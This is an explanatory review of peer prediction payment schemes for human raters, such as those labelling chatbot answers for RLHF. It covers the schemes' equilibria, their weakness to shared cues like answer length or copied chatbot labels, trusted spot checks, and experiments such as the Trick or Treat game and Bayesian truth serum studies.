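A rater gets one point for matching a peer on an item they both labelled. The requester then takes one of the rater's other items and a different one of the peer's, and subtracts a point if those two labels match. Raters don't know which items it will use for which purpose. The expected score is

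$$P(\text{match on the same item}) - P(\text{match on different items})$$

In the candy example, two honest children at the same house match 63% of the time. At separate houses, they match 50.5% of the time by chance (0.45² + 0.55²). Honest children therefore earn 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 points on average. If both always say M, they always match, whether at the same house or different ones, and earn exactly 0. Tossing a coin also earns 0 on average. The requester doesn't need to know the proportions of candy to calculate any of these scores.

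The score also rises with effort. A rater who reads half the items and tosses a coin for the rest earns half as much, or 0.0625 points. If reading an item costs Lena 20 cents' worth of effort, she has a reason to read when a point is worth at least $1.60 and her peer reads too. If the peer always clicks the first answer, Lena earns 0 whether she reads or not. It is therefore still an equilibrium for both to click blindly, but they no longer earn a bonus for it.

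This scheme assumes that raters have no reason to expect one item to differ from another before reading them, and that they share no easily checked cue, such as the length of an answer. It also assumes only two possible labels, because exact matches are a poor measure of agreement on a finer scale.

For example, suppose raters can say that A is much better, that A is slightly better or that B is better. They use these labels 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Two raters give the same label to 58% of shared items, and on another 22% they both prefer A but disagree about how much better it is. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest raters earn 0.58 − 0.34 = 0.24 points. But if everyone says "much better" whenever they prefer A, they earn 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28, and the requester loses the distinction between "much better" and "slightly better".

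Shnayder and colleagues' alternative, called Correlated Agreement, treats two different labels as agreeing if one makes the other more likely than usual. For labels *i* and *j*, the requester looks at

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i, j) - P(i)P(j)$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that one rater sees *i* and the other sees *j* on the same item. If this number is positive, the pair counts as a match. "Much better" and "slightly better" now match each other, so honesty earns 0.28 as well.

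Raters who drop the distinction between "much better" and "slightly better" still earn 0.28. Shnayder and colleagues call their guarantee "informed truthfulness", meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than ignoring the items. Lena therefore can't profit by not reading, but she has no reason to report how much better A is. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the scheme gives a strict reason for honesty if no two labels have the same pattern of matches. In this example, "much better" and "slightly better" have the same pattern, so that condition fails.

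The requester needs to know which pairs of labels tend to occur together, but not how often each occurs. It can estimate this from the reports if it has enough of them, though the guarantee is then only approximate. The extra work can be worthwhile, since Shnayder and colleagues found that grades students gave each other on a large online course platform violated the condition that the exact-match score needs with more than two labels.

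### Paying more for rare matches

The peer truth serum is another way to correct for chance agreement. The 2016 version by Radanovic and co-authors divides the payment for a match by how common the label is across similar items. If "lynx" makes up 10% of labels and "Iberian lynx" 1%, a match on "Iberian lynx" pays ten times as much. The expert should then name the species if she thinks her partner is at least a tenth as likely to write "Iberian lynx" as "lynx".

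This also solves the problem of the houses that give out M&M's 60% and 90% of the time. Overall, 75% of the candies are M&M's, so a match on M pays $1.33 and a match on G pays $4. A child with a G now expects $1.36 from honesty and $0.88 from lying, while a child with an M expects $1.04 from honesty and $0.88 from lying. Honest children average $1.12. If all the children always said M, M's share of the reports would rise to 100% and each match would pay only $1.

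Each rater needs to label only one item, but the requester needs enough reports from others to estimate how common each label is. The scheme also requires labels to be what Shnayder and colleagues call "self-predicting", meaning that seeing a label raises the chance that a peer saw the same label by a larger factor than it raises the chance of any other label. A species so obscure that no peer could name it would fail this condition, and the expert would earn more by reporting "lynx", however large the payment for a match.

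### Can honesty be a dominant strategy?

In all these schemes, honesty is the best choice only if other raters are honest. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gives a stronger guarantee, and when there are two possible answers, its scheme needs two raters to label only four items in common.

Kong's payment can be calculated by splitting the four items into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both raters' answers changed in the same direction from the first item to the second, for example from M to G. It scores −1 if their answers changed in opposite directions, and 0 if either rater gave the same answer to both items. The requester multiplies the two scores to get the payment. In the candy example, each pair scores 0.125 on average when both raters are honest, so the payment averages 0.125², or about 0.016.

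Suppose one rater sometimes lies, using the same strategy on every item. This multiplies both average scores by the same number, which is between −1 and 1, so it multiplies her average payment by the square of that number. The square can't be more than 1, so she can't raise her average payment by lying, whatever her peer does. Always swapping the labels multiplies both average scores by −1, so it earns the same average payment as honesty.

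Kong's proof applies to raters who already have an opinion. Kong points out that no scheme of this kind can motivate Lena to read if nobody else does, because her report would have nothing to match.

The payment is also mostly luck. Honest children in the example get nothing about 93% of the time, gain a point about 4% of the time and lose one nearly 3% of the time. A rater who minds losing a point twice as much as she enjoys gaining one would be better off always saying M, which always pays zero. The requester can reduce the luck by averaging over more items, but the guarantee still applies only to average pay.

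Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this is a general problem, because requesters often prefer payment rules that are not proportional to the score, such as a bonus for reaching a threshold. Honesty can give a rater the best average score without giving the best chance of earning the bonus. They call a scheme stochastically dominant if, when a rater's peers are honest, honesty gives the rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as dishonesty does. No earlier scheme had this property without strong assumptions, but they prove that a new one does when there are two possible answers.

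### Written feedback

Written comments are harder to compare than labels because two raters almost never write the same words. Lu and colleagues compare them by using a language model to estimate how probable the second rater's comment is, given the first rater's. The first rater earns more if her comment makes the second more predictable.

Suppose Ruth writes that the letter about the boiler gives the wrong legal deadline. If Omar also mentions the deadline, Ruth's comment makes his easier for the model to predict. A comment such as "clear and helpful" would help the model much less. But a plain summary of the letter could also help it predict Omar's comment, without showing that the rater judged anything.

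A second version of the scheme first gives the model a synopsis of the item, such as a research paper's abstract. The rater then earns money only for what her review adds to the synopsis, not for summarizing the item. Lu and colleagues also have a model rewrite each review in a standard style before scoring it, so that people don't gain by writing like one another.

Careful, honest reviewing is provably an approximate equilibrium if the model's predictions are accurate enough. On real reviews from a machine learning conference, both versions gave human reviews the highest average scores, followed by GPT-4's reviews and then GPT-3.5's. The version with a synopsis penalised the AI reviews more heavily than the other version did.

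These results are encouraging for a requester worried about pasted comments, but they depend on the human reviews containing something the AI reviews lack. Both AI models are now old. A current chatbot may well notice the same flaws as a careful reviewer, and its review would then probably score well too. The tests also scored existing reviews, so they don't show how people would write if their pay depended on the score.

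### Comparing two chatbot answers

Comparisons don't fit easily into schemes that need several similar items, because a rater's choices are connected. If most people prefer answer A to B and B to C, they will probably also prefer A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this connection.

Suppose Ruth compares answers A and B to the tenant's question and chooses A. One colleague compares B with a third answer, C, and another compares A with C. If Ruth is right that A is better than B, her colleagues are more likely to rank C below A and above B than to rank it above A and below B. She gains two points if they prefer A to C and C to B, loses two if they prefer B to C and C to A, and gets nothing otherwise.

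For example, suppose raters recognise the better of two answers 90% of the time when comparing the best and worst of the three, and 70% of the time otherwise. If the other raters are honest, Ruth averages 0.32 points per comparison by being honest too, 0 by choosing without reading, and −0.32 by always picking the answer she thinks is worse. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that it gives raters a higher average score than any other equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy, except the one in which they all swap the labels.

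The requester has to collect comparisons that link up in this way, which could mean up to six times as many as it planned. The extra comparisons would still be useful for training a reward model, but a requester that normally shows raters two answers to each prompt would need to generate a third.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to a much simpler method, in which each rater ranks a set of answers and the requester pays for every pair that the rater and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. This is a form of output agreement, but the paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium under common models of ranking. Honesty is also stochastically dominant as long as the peer is honest, so it remains the best choice for a rater who is risk-averse or trying to reach a pass mark.

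Paying for agreement fails in the lynx example because "lynx" is the more likely answer before anyone looks closely. When two chatbot answers appear in random order, neither is more likely to be the better one beforehand, so a rater who thinks A is better should also expect a peer to prefer A. The proof requires that nothing distinguishes the answers in advance and that every rater is more likely to order them correctly than incorrectly, though some raters can be more accurate than others. But if raters can coordinate on a feature unrelated to quality, such as length, they can still agree more often by ignoring the content.

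Both schemes assume that there is one underlying order of quality and that raters see it imperfectly, so neither protects raters who honestly disagree with the others. If Omar knows that he likes friendly letters more than most of his colleagues do, he should expect to lose money by reporting that preference. These schemes don't suit a requester who wants each preference to count as a vote.

Both papers tested their payments on a dataset of people's sushi preferences. The data don't fit the theory perfectly, but the 2024 scheme still gave a stronger incentive for honesty than for misreporting. In the 2026 tests, which also used simulated rankings, the payments tracked the quality of reports better than any of the alternatives did. The payments didn't influence what people said about the sushi in either case.

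In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed a scheme specifically for RLHF, called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They modelled raters as choosing both how much effort to make and whether to be honest, and defined three properties that a good scheme should have. In the abstract, they write that they "hope to prove" their scheme has all three, and don't claim to have proved that it has any of them. No later paper with the proofs seems to be public.

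One of the three properties, "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", may mean that raters can never settle into an equilibrium in which they ignore the answers. If so, it will be hard to achieve, because Waggoner and Chen proved that almost all schemes without a known answer have such an equilibrium. The new model would need some extra restriction to rule it out.

The table compares the schemes for raters who care only about their pay.

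| Scheme | What raters report | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | A label | Nothing about what the requester or raters know | Raters report what is common knowledge among them |
| Original peer prediction | A label | The requester and raters know how often each kind of item produces each opinion | Honesty is an equilibrium, but ignoring the item may pay more |
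| Bayesian truth serum | A label and a prediction of others' labels | Raters share the same prior beliefs, and there are very many of them | Honesty is an equilibrium and pays at least as much as any other |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme | One of two labels on each of several items | Items are alike in advance, and raters' opinions tend to agree | Honesty pays more than any other strategy except swapping the labels |
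| Correlated Agreement | Labels on several items | Items are alike in advance, and the requester knows or can estimate which labels go together | No strategy pays more than honesty, and ignoring the items pays less |
| Peer truth serum | A label on at least one item | There are many reports on similar items, and each label predicts itself best | Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium |
| Kong's scheme | Labels on at least four items, or more if there are more than two options | Items are alike in advance, and each rater uses one strategy throughout | Honesty is a dominant strategy for raters who already have an opinion |
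| Lu and colleagues' scheme | A written review | A language model can predict one review from another accurately enough | Careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium |
| *Carrot and Stick* | One comparison | Raters see the same order of quality imperfectly, and comparisons link up in threes | Honesty is an equilibrium, and no other in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more |
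| Ordinal agreement | A ranking or comparison | Nothing distinguishes the answers in advance, and each rater is right more often than wrong | Honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given payment if peers are honest |
| Acyclic Peer Agreement | Comparisons | Raters choose both their effort and whether to be honest | Nothing proved so far |

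## Are a few trusted checks better than comparing raters with each other?

Most peer prediction schemes assume that a rater learns only one thing about an item, her signal. But raters who compare two chatbot answers can also all see which one is longer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that such shared cues undermine peer prediction, and that a requester who can get a few trusted ratings may do better without it.

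### A cue that everyone can see

The main example is a class of students who grade each other's essays. Judging an essay takes effort, but anyone can see its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes. Likewise, someone could review a restaurant by its decor or a film by its trailer. In the simplest version of the model, such a cue takes no effort to observe, looks the same to every rater and has nothing to do with quality.

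In the Halloween example, suppose half the houses have red doors and half have blue ones, regardless of which candy they give out. If every child says M at a red door and G at a blue one, two children always match at the same house and match half the time at different houses. Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task score, which subtracts the chance of a match on different items, gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, compared with 0.125 for honest children.

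Always saying M earns nothing under this score. But door colour varies from house to house, as candy does, so the payment rule rewards reports based on door colour as if they were real information. The average payments in the candy example show that other schemes have the same weakness.

| Scheme | Everyone reports their candy | Everyone reports the door |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.63 | 1 |
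| Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.25 | 2 |
| Kong's scheme | 0.016 | 0.25 |

Kong proved that honesty is a dominant strategy in her scheme, but the proof assumes that raters have no shared cue to coordinate on.

For chatbot answers, raters can use length as a shared cue, like door colour. If the requester shows the two answers in random order, the longer one comes first about half the time, so raters who always choose it match perfectly while their answers seem to vary. Under the multi-task score, following a cue that points to each option half the time scores higher than honesty in the candy example, as long as two raters read the cue the same way more than 62.5% of the time. It also takes less effort.

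### What reports alone can't reveal

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this. It covers any scheme that pays raters based only on their reports, works for any group of three or more raters, and doesn't require the requester to know how the raters' signals are related. Nearly all the schemes in the literature meet these conditions, but the original peer prediction scheme and the Bayesian truth serum do not.

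The proof swaps the roles of the cue and the raters' considered opinion. Suppose a scheme can elicit two kinds of information and pays more for one of them. In some possible setting, the better-paid kind is the cue and the other is the raters' considered opinion, so the raters earn more by reporting the cue. Even if the scheme pays the same for both, raters prefer the cue because it takes no effort. Every such scheme therefore has a setting in which all the raters are better off copying a cue than reading carefully and reporting honestly.

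Honesty can still pay more than any cue available to the raters if careful raters agree closely enough and reading is easy. But the requester can't tell from the reports whether these conditions hold. The theorem also doesn't show whether real raters would all settle on the same cue. That seems easy when the cue is length, but harder when a dozen cues are equally obvious.

### Checking some labels and paying a flat amount for the rest

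Gao and colleagues propose a simpler scheme. The requester gets a trusted rating for a random share of items and pays the rater according to how well her label agrees with it. For every other item, the requester pays a flat amount whatever the label.

Suppose Ruth judges correctly four times in five if she reads, and reading takes effort she values at 10 cents. The trusted expert is always right, the longer answer is right half the time, and Ruth gets a $1 bonus when a check finds that she agrees with the expert. Reading raises her chance of passing a check by 30 percentage points, so it pays if the requester checks at least a third of the items:

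$$p \times \$1 \times (0.8 - 0.5) \ge \$0.10$$

This is the basic condition for ordinary checks, with the cue-copier in the role of the careless rater. Ruth's pay doesn't depend on what Omar does, just as with a gold question, so honesty is her dominant strategy.

Checking can persuade Ruth to read the answers even if the cue is related to quality, as long as reading is sufficiently more accurate than relying on the cue. If the longer answer were always right, no amount of checking would persuade her to read, but the requester would have no reason to want her to.

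### Why adding peer prediction can require more checks

Gao and colleagues show that paying for the unchecked items by peer prediction can backfire, even though paying a flat amount for them seems wasteful.

Suppose the requester pays for unchecked items by the multi-task score, at $1 a point. Ruth and Omar match 68% of the time when both are honest, so they average 18 cents on these items, while copying the longer answer earns them 50 cents. On checked items, honesty earns 80 cents and copying 50. After subtracting the effort of reading, honesty pays them at least as much as copying only if

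$$0.8p + 0.18(1-p) - 0.10 \ge 0.5$$

The requester therefore has to check about 68% of the items, twice as many as with flat pay. It could instead check enough items that copying is no longer an equilibrium, but that takes 75%. Both options require extra checks because the peer payments reward copying.

The general theorem applies if copying the cue would be an equilibrium, and would leave raters better off than honesty, when reading took no effort and the requester checked nothing. The combined scheme then needs at least as many checks as flat pay does, however much effort reading really takes. Gao and colleagues found that every scheme they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the signals met this condition. They assumed that the cue is equally likely to point to each label and, for schemes that also ask raters for predictions, that the scoring rule treats all labels alike.

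Their result depends heavily on the standard they chose, which is how many checks it takes to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. If Ruth expects Omar to read, the multi-task score already pays her 18 cents for reading and nothing for clicking the longer answer. Reading takes her only 10 cents' worth of effort, so the requester doesn't need any checks. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against peer prediction when the requester fears that raters will settle on a cue, but not when there is good reason to think they won't.

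### Three years of peer grading

Two of the people who proved the theorem had already tried trusted checks on students. In *Mechanical TA*, Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) describe a peer grading system they used over three years, including for weekly essays in a class of about 70. Teaching assistants evaluated the reviews of students who had not yet shown they could review well, and spot-checked the others' reviews. Students also did calibration reviews to gain experience quickly. Wright and his co-authors say weekly essays would have been impossible if a teaching assistant had had to grade every one.

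They report evidence that the system supported students' learning, and Gao and colleagues cite the trial as showing that the approach works in practice. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the grading was accurate. The system also combined spot checks with practice and close supervision of unproven reviewers, so the benefit can't be attributed to the checks alone. And students who will see their teaching assistant again may be more careful than strangers on a labelling platform.

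Dawson (2015) reports that students found the calibration helpful and that course staff were satisfied with it, but that many students still doubted their classmates' ability to review.

*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes the original system as a prototype unsuitable for use at scale. The new system estimates how well each student grades and uses these estimates to direct the assistants' checks. In a later paper with the same main title, Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown (2024) report evidence from four offerings of a large undergraduate class that the new system is effective.

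Directed checks could help requesters too. Gao and colleagues assume that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what raters report, and suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. For example, a requester could check more often when a group of raters keeps choosing the longer answer.

### When trusted ratings are scarce or unreliable

Gao and colleagues allow trusted ratings to be noisy, but noise makes them less useful. If the expert in Ruth's example is also right only four times in five, Ruth passes 68% of checks by reading and 50% by clicking the longer answer, so the requester has to check 56% of the items instead of 33%. Bias is worse than noise. If the expert also favours long answers, the checks reward Ruth for clicking the longer answer, which they were meant to prevent.

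Some questions have no trusted rating to check raters against. An expert can tell whether the letter about the boiler gives the right deadline, but not whether Omar really prefers the friendlier letter.

Trusted ratings are also expensive. If each one costs $5, checking a third of the items adds $1.67 to the cost of every label. De Alfaro and colleagues reduce the number needed by arranging raters in layers. Each rater's pay depends on agreeing with someone in the layer above who has a reason to read the item, so relying on the cue is no longer attractive. Goel and Faltings's Deep Bayesian Trust Mechanism (2019) also reduces the number of checks, by using other raters' reports.

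Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a different remedy in 2018. They assume that careful raters can see everything careless raters see. For example, someone who has read two answers also knows which is longer. Their scheme pays careful raters for correctly predicting what careless ones will report. This rewards raters for knowing about the cue without encouraging them to use it as their answer, but it only works if the assumption holds.

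### How many checks is a peer scheme worth?

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that Gao and colleagues' comparison is unfair to peer prediction for two reasons. First, it holds payments fixed. A larger bonus reduces the number of checks needed, so that number alone is a poor measure of how good a scheme is. Second, the model pays for each item separately, although a tournament that pays raters by rank can often motivate the same effort for less money.

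Xu and colleagues object mainly to the assumption that raters share a cue perfectly. In Gao and colleagues' theorem, raters are paid more for copying this cue than for reporting honestly, even when reading takes no effort. Xu and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming the peer scheme can't replace any checks, so it is unsurprising that adding the scheme doesn't help.

They accept that the criticism still matters wherever such cues exist. Their example is close to RLHF. It is much easier to judge whether a chatbot's answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true, and labels based on how answers sound could lead chatbots to make things up.

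Xu and colleagues propose measuring each peer scheme by its "spot check equivalence", the share of items that a requester would have to compare with the correct answer to do equally well. A scheme worth 50% motivates a given effort for the same total pay as checking half the items, and a scheme worth 0% does no better than paying people at random. Under tournament pay, what matters is how much a rater's score responds to effort compared with how much it varies by luck:

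$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{rise in average score per unit of extra effort}}{\text{standard deviation of the score}}$$

The simulation had 50 raters and 500 items, with five raters per item and four possible labels. The careful raters' accuracy was based on real data from Mechanical Turk. When raters made a fairly high effort, Correlated Agreement performed as well as checking a little under 50% of the items, while output agreement and the peer truth serum performed as well as checking more than 60%. With 500 items, either of those two methods would replace more than 300 trusted ratings, which would cost more than $1,500 at $5 each.

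Correlated Agreement improved when each rater labelled more items, because more data makes it easier to estimate which labels go together. Kong's scheme did badly because its payments are so noisy. All the peer schemes were much less useful when effort was low, because a careless peer's labels are a poor standard of comparison. Introducing peer prediction may therefore do less than a requester hopes if raters have already stopped reading the items.

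These figures are probably too optimistic for comparisons of chatbot answers. Xu and colleagues assumed that raters report honestly and that careless raters guess at random, independently of each other. The simulated raters cannot coordinate, for example by agreeing to choose the longer answer. This helps explain why output agreement, one of the easiest schemes to exploit, ranked near the top. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that tournaments create a new temptation, because a rater who is unlikely to win honestly may do better by making her score more erratic.

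### Do the payments go to the careful raters?

A scheme can give everyone the right incentive on average and still pay individuals unfairly. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They use the term "measurement integrity" for a scheme's ability to pay people according to the quality of their reports.

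They tested this on simulated students and on peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. In the simulation, each student graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Most peer prediction schemes tracked grading quality worse than simple baselines, such as rewarding students according to how close their grades were to the average.

But the schemes that tracked quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. This makes sense, because the average grade stops being a good standard once graders try to guess it instead of reporting honestly. Burrell and Schoenebeck improved some schemes on both counts by adding a statistical model that estimates how harsh and reliable each grader is.

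A student grades a few dozen submissions in a course, while a paid rater may label thousands of items, so luck should matter less for AI companies. But more data wouldn't protect the companies from raters who copy a cue they can spot with little effort, and would only make those raters' rewards more reliable. Burrell and Schoenebeck left such cues for later work.

### When the shared cue is a chatbot

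A chatbot's answers are a much better cue for raters than length, because they are nearly free, vary from item to item, and are often right.

Trusted checks are therefore a weak defence, as they are against raters who accept an AI's suggestions. If the chatbot agrees with the expert as often as Ruth does when she reads, no bonus for agreeing with the expert will make reading worthwhile.

Zhang and colleagues propose a version of peer prediction for this problem. The requester gets its own labels from a chatbot, groups the items by those labels, and applies Correlated Agreement separately within each group. Raters earn points only for agreement that the chatbot's label doesn't explain.

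For example, suppose Ruth, Omar and the chatbot are each right four times in five, independently, and A is the better answer half the time. Among the items where the chatbot picks A, Ruth and Omar match on the same item 68% of the time and on different items 56% of the time. They earn about 0.12 points, less than the 0.18 they would earn without the sorting. If they both copy the chatbot's labels, they say A on every item in the group, so they match 100% of the time on both the same item and different items, and earn nothing.

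A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the labels raters copy from it won't always match the requester's sample. If each run differs from the chatbot's usual label one time in ten, two raters who copy from separate runs also earn about 0.12, because the requester's sample no longer accounts for enough of their agreement.

Zhang and colleagues give two guarantees. The first is that no strategy earns noticeably more than careful honesty if the requester's chatbot labels account for nearly all the agreement between copiers and nearly all the relationship between copiers' labels and the right answer. The second needs a weaker condition, but assumes that raters either report honestly or don't use their own judgement on an item at all. The condition is that honest raters agree with each other, beyond what the chatbot's labels explain, more than copiers agree with each other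 or with honest raters.

They tested these assumptions with five language models on two sets of human labels. One contained 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other contained 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each with labels from two ordinary raters and two experts on Prolific. When the requester and the copiers used the same model, the weaker assumption generally held, but the stronger one generally failed even then. Before the correction, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to the human labels than two experts' labels were to each other, and the correction reversed this.

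To test detection, they replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The researchers then measured how often each method ranked an original rater above a cheater. On the comparisons of chatbot answers, the new method did so 85% of the time on average, against 65–70% for the alternatives, including output agreement and ordinary Correlated Agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, every alternative scored 45% or less, which is worse than chance. On the social media comments, the new method was only one to two percentage points better than ordinary Correlated Agreement.

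The large gain on comparisons is good news for RLHF, but the requester used the same model as the cheaters, which is an unusual advantage. When the requester doesn't know which model the cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and keeping the lowest. The requester doesn't need a chatbot label for every item, because labeling half the items was usually enough to beat ordinary Correlated Agreement.

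All five models are now old. If newer chatbots agree with people more closely, careful raters will add less information beyond the chatbots' answers, and their scores will move closer to the copiers'. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if chatbots become much better than people at a task, the method could reward raters for sharing the same mistakes.

The weaker guarantee also doesn't cover raters who combine their own label with the chatbot's, for instance by reporting a comment as toxic if either label is "toxic". Two raters who do this can sometimes earn more than honest ones. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies too complicated to be common, but a rater who reads a comment and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion may do much the same thing without meaning to cheat.

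## How do people behave when paid by peer prediction?

The Halloween example comes from *Trick or Treat*, an experiment in which Gao and colleagues recruited 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers to play 861 games. The workers received candy and decided what to tell the clown. The inventors of peer prediction had argued that people would probably settle on honesty, because they can't easily coordinate and many prefer to tell the truth. Gao and colleagues tested whether people do settle on honesty.

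### Playing the clown's game

In the peer prediction games, each person played 20 or 30 rounds with two or three others. Players couldn't talk to each other but could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each player earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which could be from 10 cents to $1.50. Everyone first completed a tutorial and passed a quiz on the rules.

The first group played with the payment table described earlier, which pays each player $1.50 if everyone says M and an average of $0.91 if everyone is honest. The share of games in which everyone said M regardless of their candy rose from 8% to about 46%. Players earned an average of $1.13 a round, more than if everyone had been honest. About 15% of players were honest throughout, and no more than 5% of games ended with all three players honest.

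For the second group, Gao and colleagues paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents for any mismatch, so no answer was an obvious target. At the start, 32% of players were honest, compared with 16% in the first group, but by the end everyone was saying G in 36% of games. Gummy bears made up 55% of candies overall, and players said afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on G once they realised this. Like Carl, they worked out the majority answer and switched to it without communicating.

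The next two groups played in fours, and each player's payment depended on what the other three said. Under one rule, if all four players gave the same answer, any one of them could always earn more by switching. Players could still coordinate by having three always give one answer and the fourth always give the other, but fewer than 5% of games ended that way. Only 20% of players were honest throughout, and more than half used a strategy close to tossing a coin.

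The other rule paid players 15 cents each if they all agreed and an average of 50 cents if they were all honest. Players settled on all saying M in fewer than 2% of games, but only 16% of players were honest throughout.

No game under either of these rules ended with all four players honest. The share of honest individuals is a fairer measure, because one dishonest player is enough to keep a game from counting as honest. Even if two thirds of players were honest, a random group of four would all be honest only about 20% of the time.

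Flat pay did far better on that measure. In 411 further games, people played alone and got 90 cents a round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest in every round.

### How far the result carries over to raters

The experiment tested flat pay where it is most likely to work, because players only had to look at their candy to report honestly. Lena has to read two long answers first, and flat pay gives her no reason to read them.

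Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. That may be right, since flat pay works less well for those tasks. But raters would also be more tempted to coordinate on one answer, because doing so would save them effort as well as earn them more.

The instructions also made lying unusually acceptable. Mechanical Turk workers tend to associate misreporting with rejected work, so Gao and colleagues stressed that players could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check. This suited a test of game theory, but a labelling platform would tell its raters the opposite.

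The players also had the same partners throughout and could see what those partners claimed. A platform could make this kind of silent coordination much harder by changing each rater's peers from item to item and hiding the peers' labels. Stopping raters from talking to each other would be harder. Gao and colleagues monitored workers' online forums to discourage discussion of their experiment, which took 65 days including the pilot. A platform whose raters work for months would have to do this indefinitely.

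The comparison with flat pay is also imperfect, because the flat-pay players couldn't see anyone else's claims and so differed from the other groups in more than pay. Gao and colleagues also ran the five versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. These differences could explain some of the gap, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it. Under flat pay, 67% of players were honest throughout, compared with between 15% and 20% under the three peer rules for which Gao and colleagues report this share.

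### Telling people that honesty pays

The Halloween players could see exactly what each claim would earn. Most experiments with the Bayesian truth serum have instead hidden the formula and told participants they would earn most by answering honestly. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method".

An experiment of this kind mainly tests whether people believe the claim. If participants don't know how the formula works and never see their scores, the formula can't influence their answers. The researchers would presumably get the same results if they made the claim and then paid at random.

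The claim that honesty is rewarded may also be false, because it holds under the truth serum only if the other raters are honest too and the theory's assumptions about their beliefs are right. Lehmann describes a study by Zhou and co-authors (2019) in which experts forecast oil prices in Australia. Experts who predicted a rise of 11–25% or more than 50% scored well, but those who predicted something in between got a negative score, so an expert who expected a 40% rise would have scored higher by lying.

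Prelec suggested reassuring participants instead of explaining the formula. Lehmann compares this to an old psychology technique in which researchers tell people they are connected to a lie detector.

### What the claim changes

In Weaver and Prelec's experiments (2013), which Lehmann reviews, people said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included some made-up ones. Those told that honesty would pay claimed to recognise fewer items and were better at spotting the fakes. Some versions also paid participants for every item they claimed to recognise. This led people to claim more fakes, but the effect almost disappeared among those told that honesty would pay.

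Another of their experiments asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People who were really giving the money away donated 44%. Those who answered hypothetically said 77%, but those who answered hypothetically after being told that the truth serum rewards honesty said 47%. The claim closed about nine tenths of the gap between hypothetical and real donations.

Barrage and Lee (2010) found a smaller effect in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*. Students voted on whether their group should donate to a public good, and 40% voted for a real donation, compared with 81% for a hypothetical one. Telling students that honesty would pay lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, closing a little over a third of the gap. This worked only on women and on people without experience of such studies. Warning students that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked equally well, so a requester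 might get the same benefit without making a promise that could be false.

Telling people that the scoring rewards truthful answers can also encourage them to admit to bad behaviour. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists about ten questionable research practices, and those who were told this admitted to slightly more. Lehmann points out that the researchers also asked how many of those who had used these practices would admit it. The researchers evidently expected some people to lie, and if some do, the truth serum no longer guarantees that honesty is rewarded.

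What people are told seems to matter more than the scoring formula. The clearest sign of this comes from *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017), which asked people to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. According to Lehmann, people exaggerated less after being told that honesty would pay, and showing them their truth serum scores as well made little further difference.

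The formula gives people no reason to be honest about a coin flip, because one person's flip gives no information about anyone else's. It could even reward lying. Suppose everyone predicts that half the group will report heads, but 60% do because heads pays extra. Heads is then more common than predicted and scores 0.18, while tails scores −0.22. If people had correctly predicted the 60%, both answers would score zero. So the participants who became more honest were probably responding to what the researchers told them.

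One experiment by Weaver and Prelec provides some evidence about the formula itself. They didn't tell participants that honesty would pay, but showed them their updated scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up items as the survey went on. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that people can learn from the scores. Participants may instead have become more careful after noticing some fakes.

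### Raters and surveys

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) comes closest to testing the claim on AI raters. It compared several incentive schemes for people judging the quality of online content. Lehmann reports that raters were significantly more accurate when told that the truth serum rewarded honesty than when their pay depended directly on accuracy.

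This result is surprising because paying for accuracy should be the stronger incentive. The description of the truth serum may have made raters think about how other people would judge the content, which could help them reach the standard answer. If so, the same instructions might make labels worse when the requester wants each rater's own preference, because Omar would start thinking about his colleagues' tastes.

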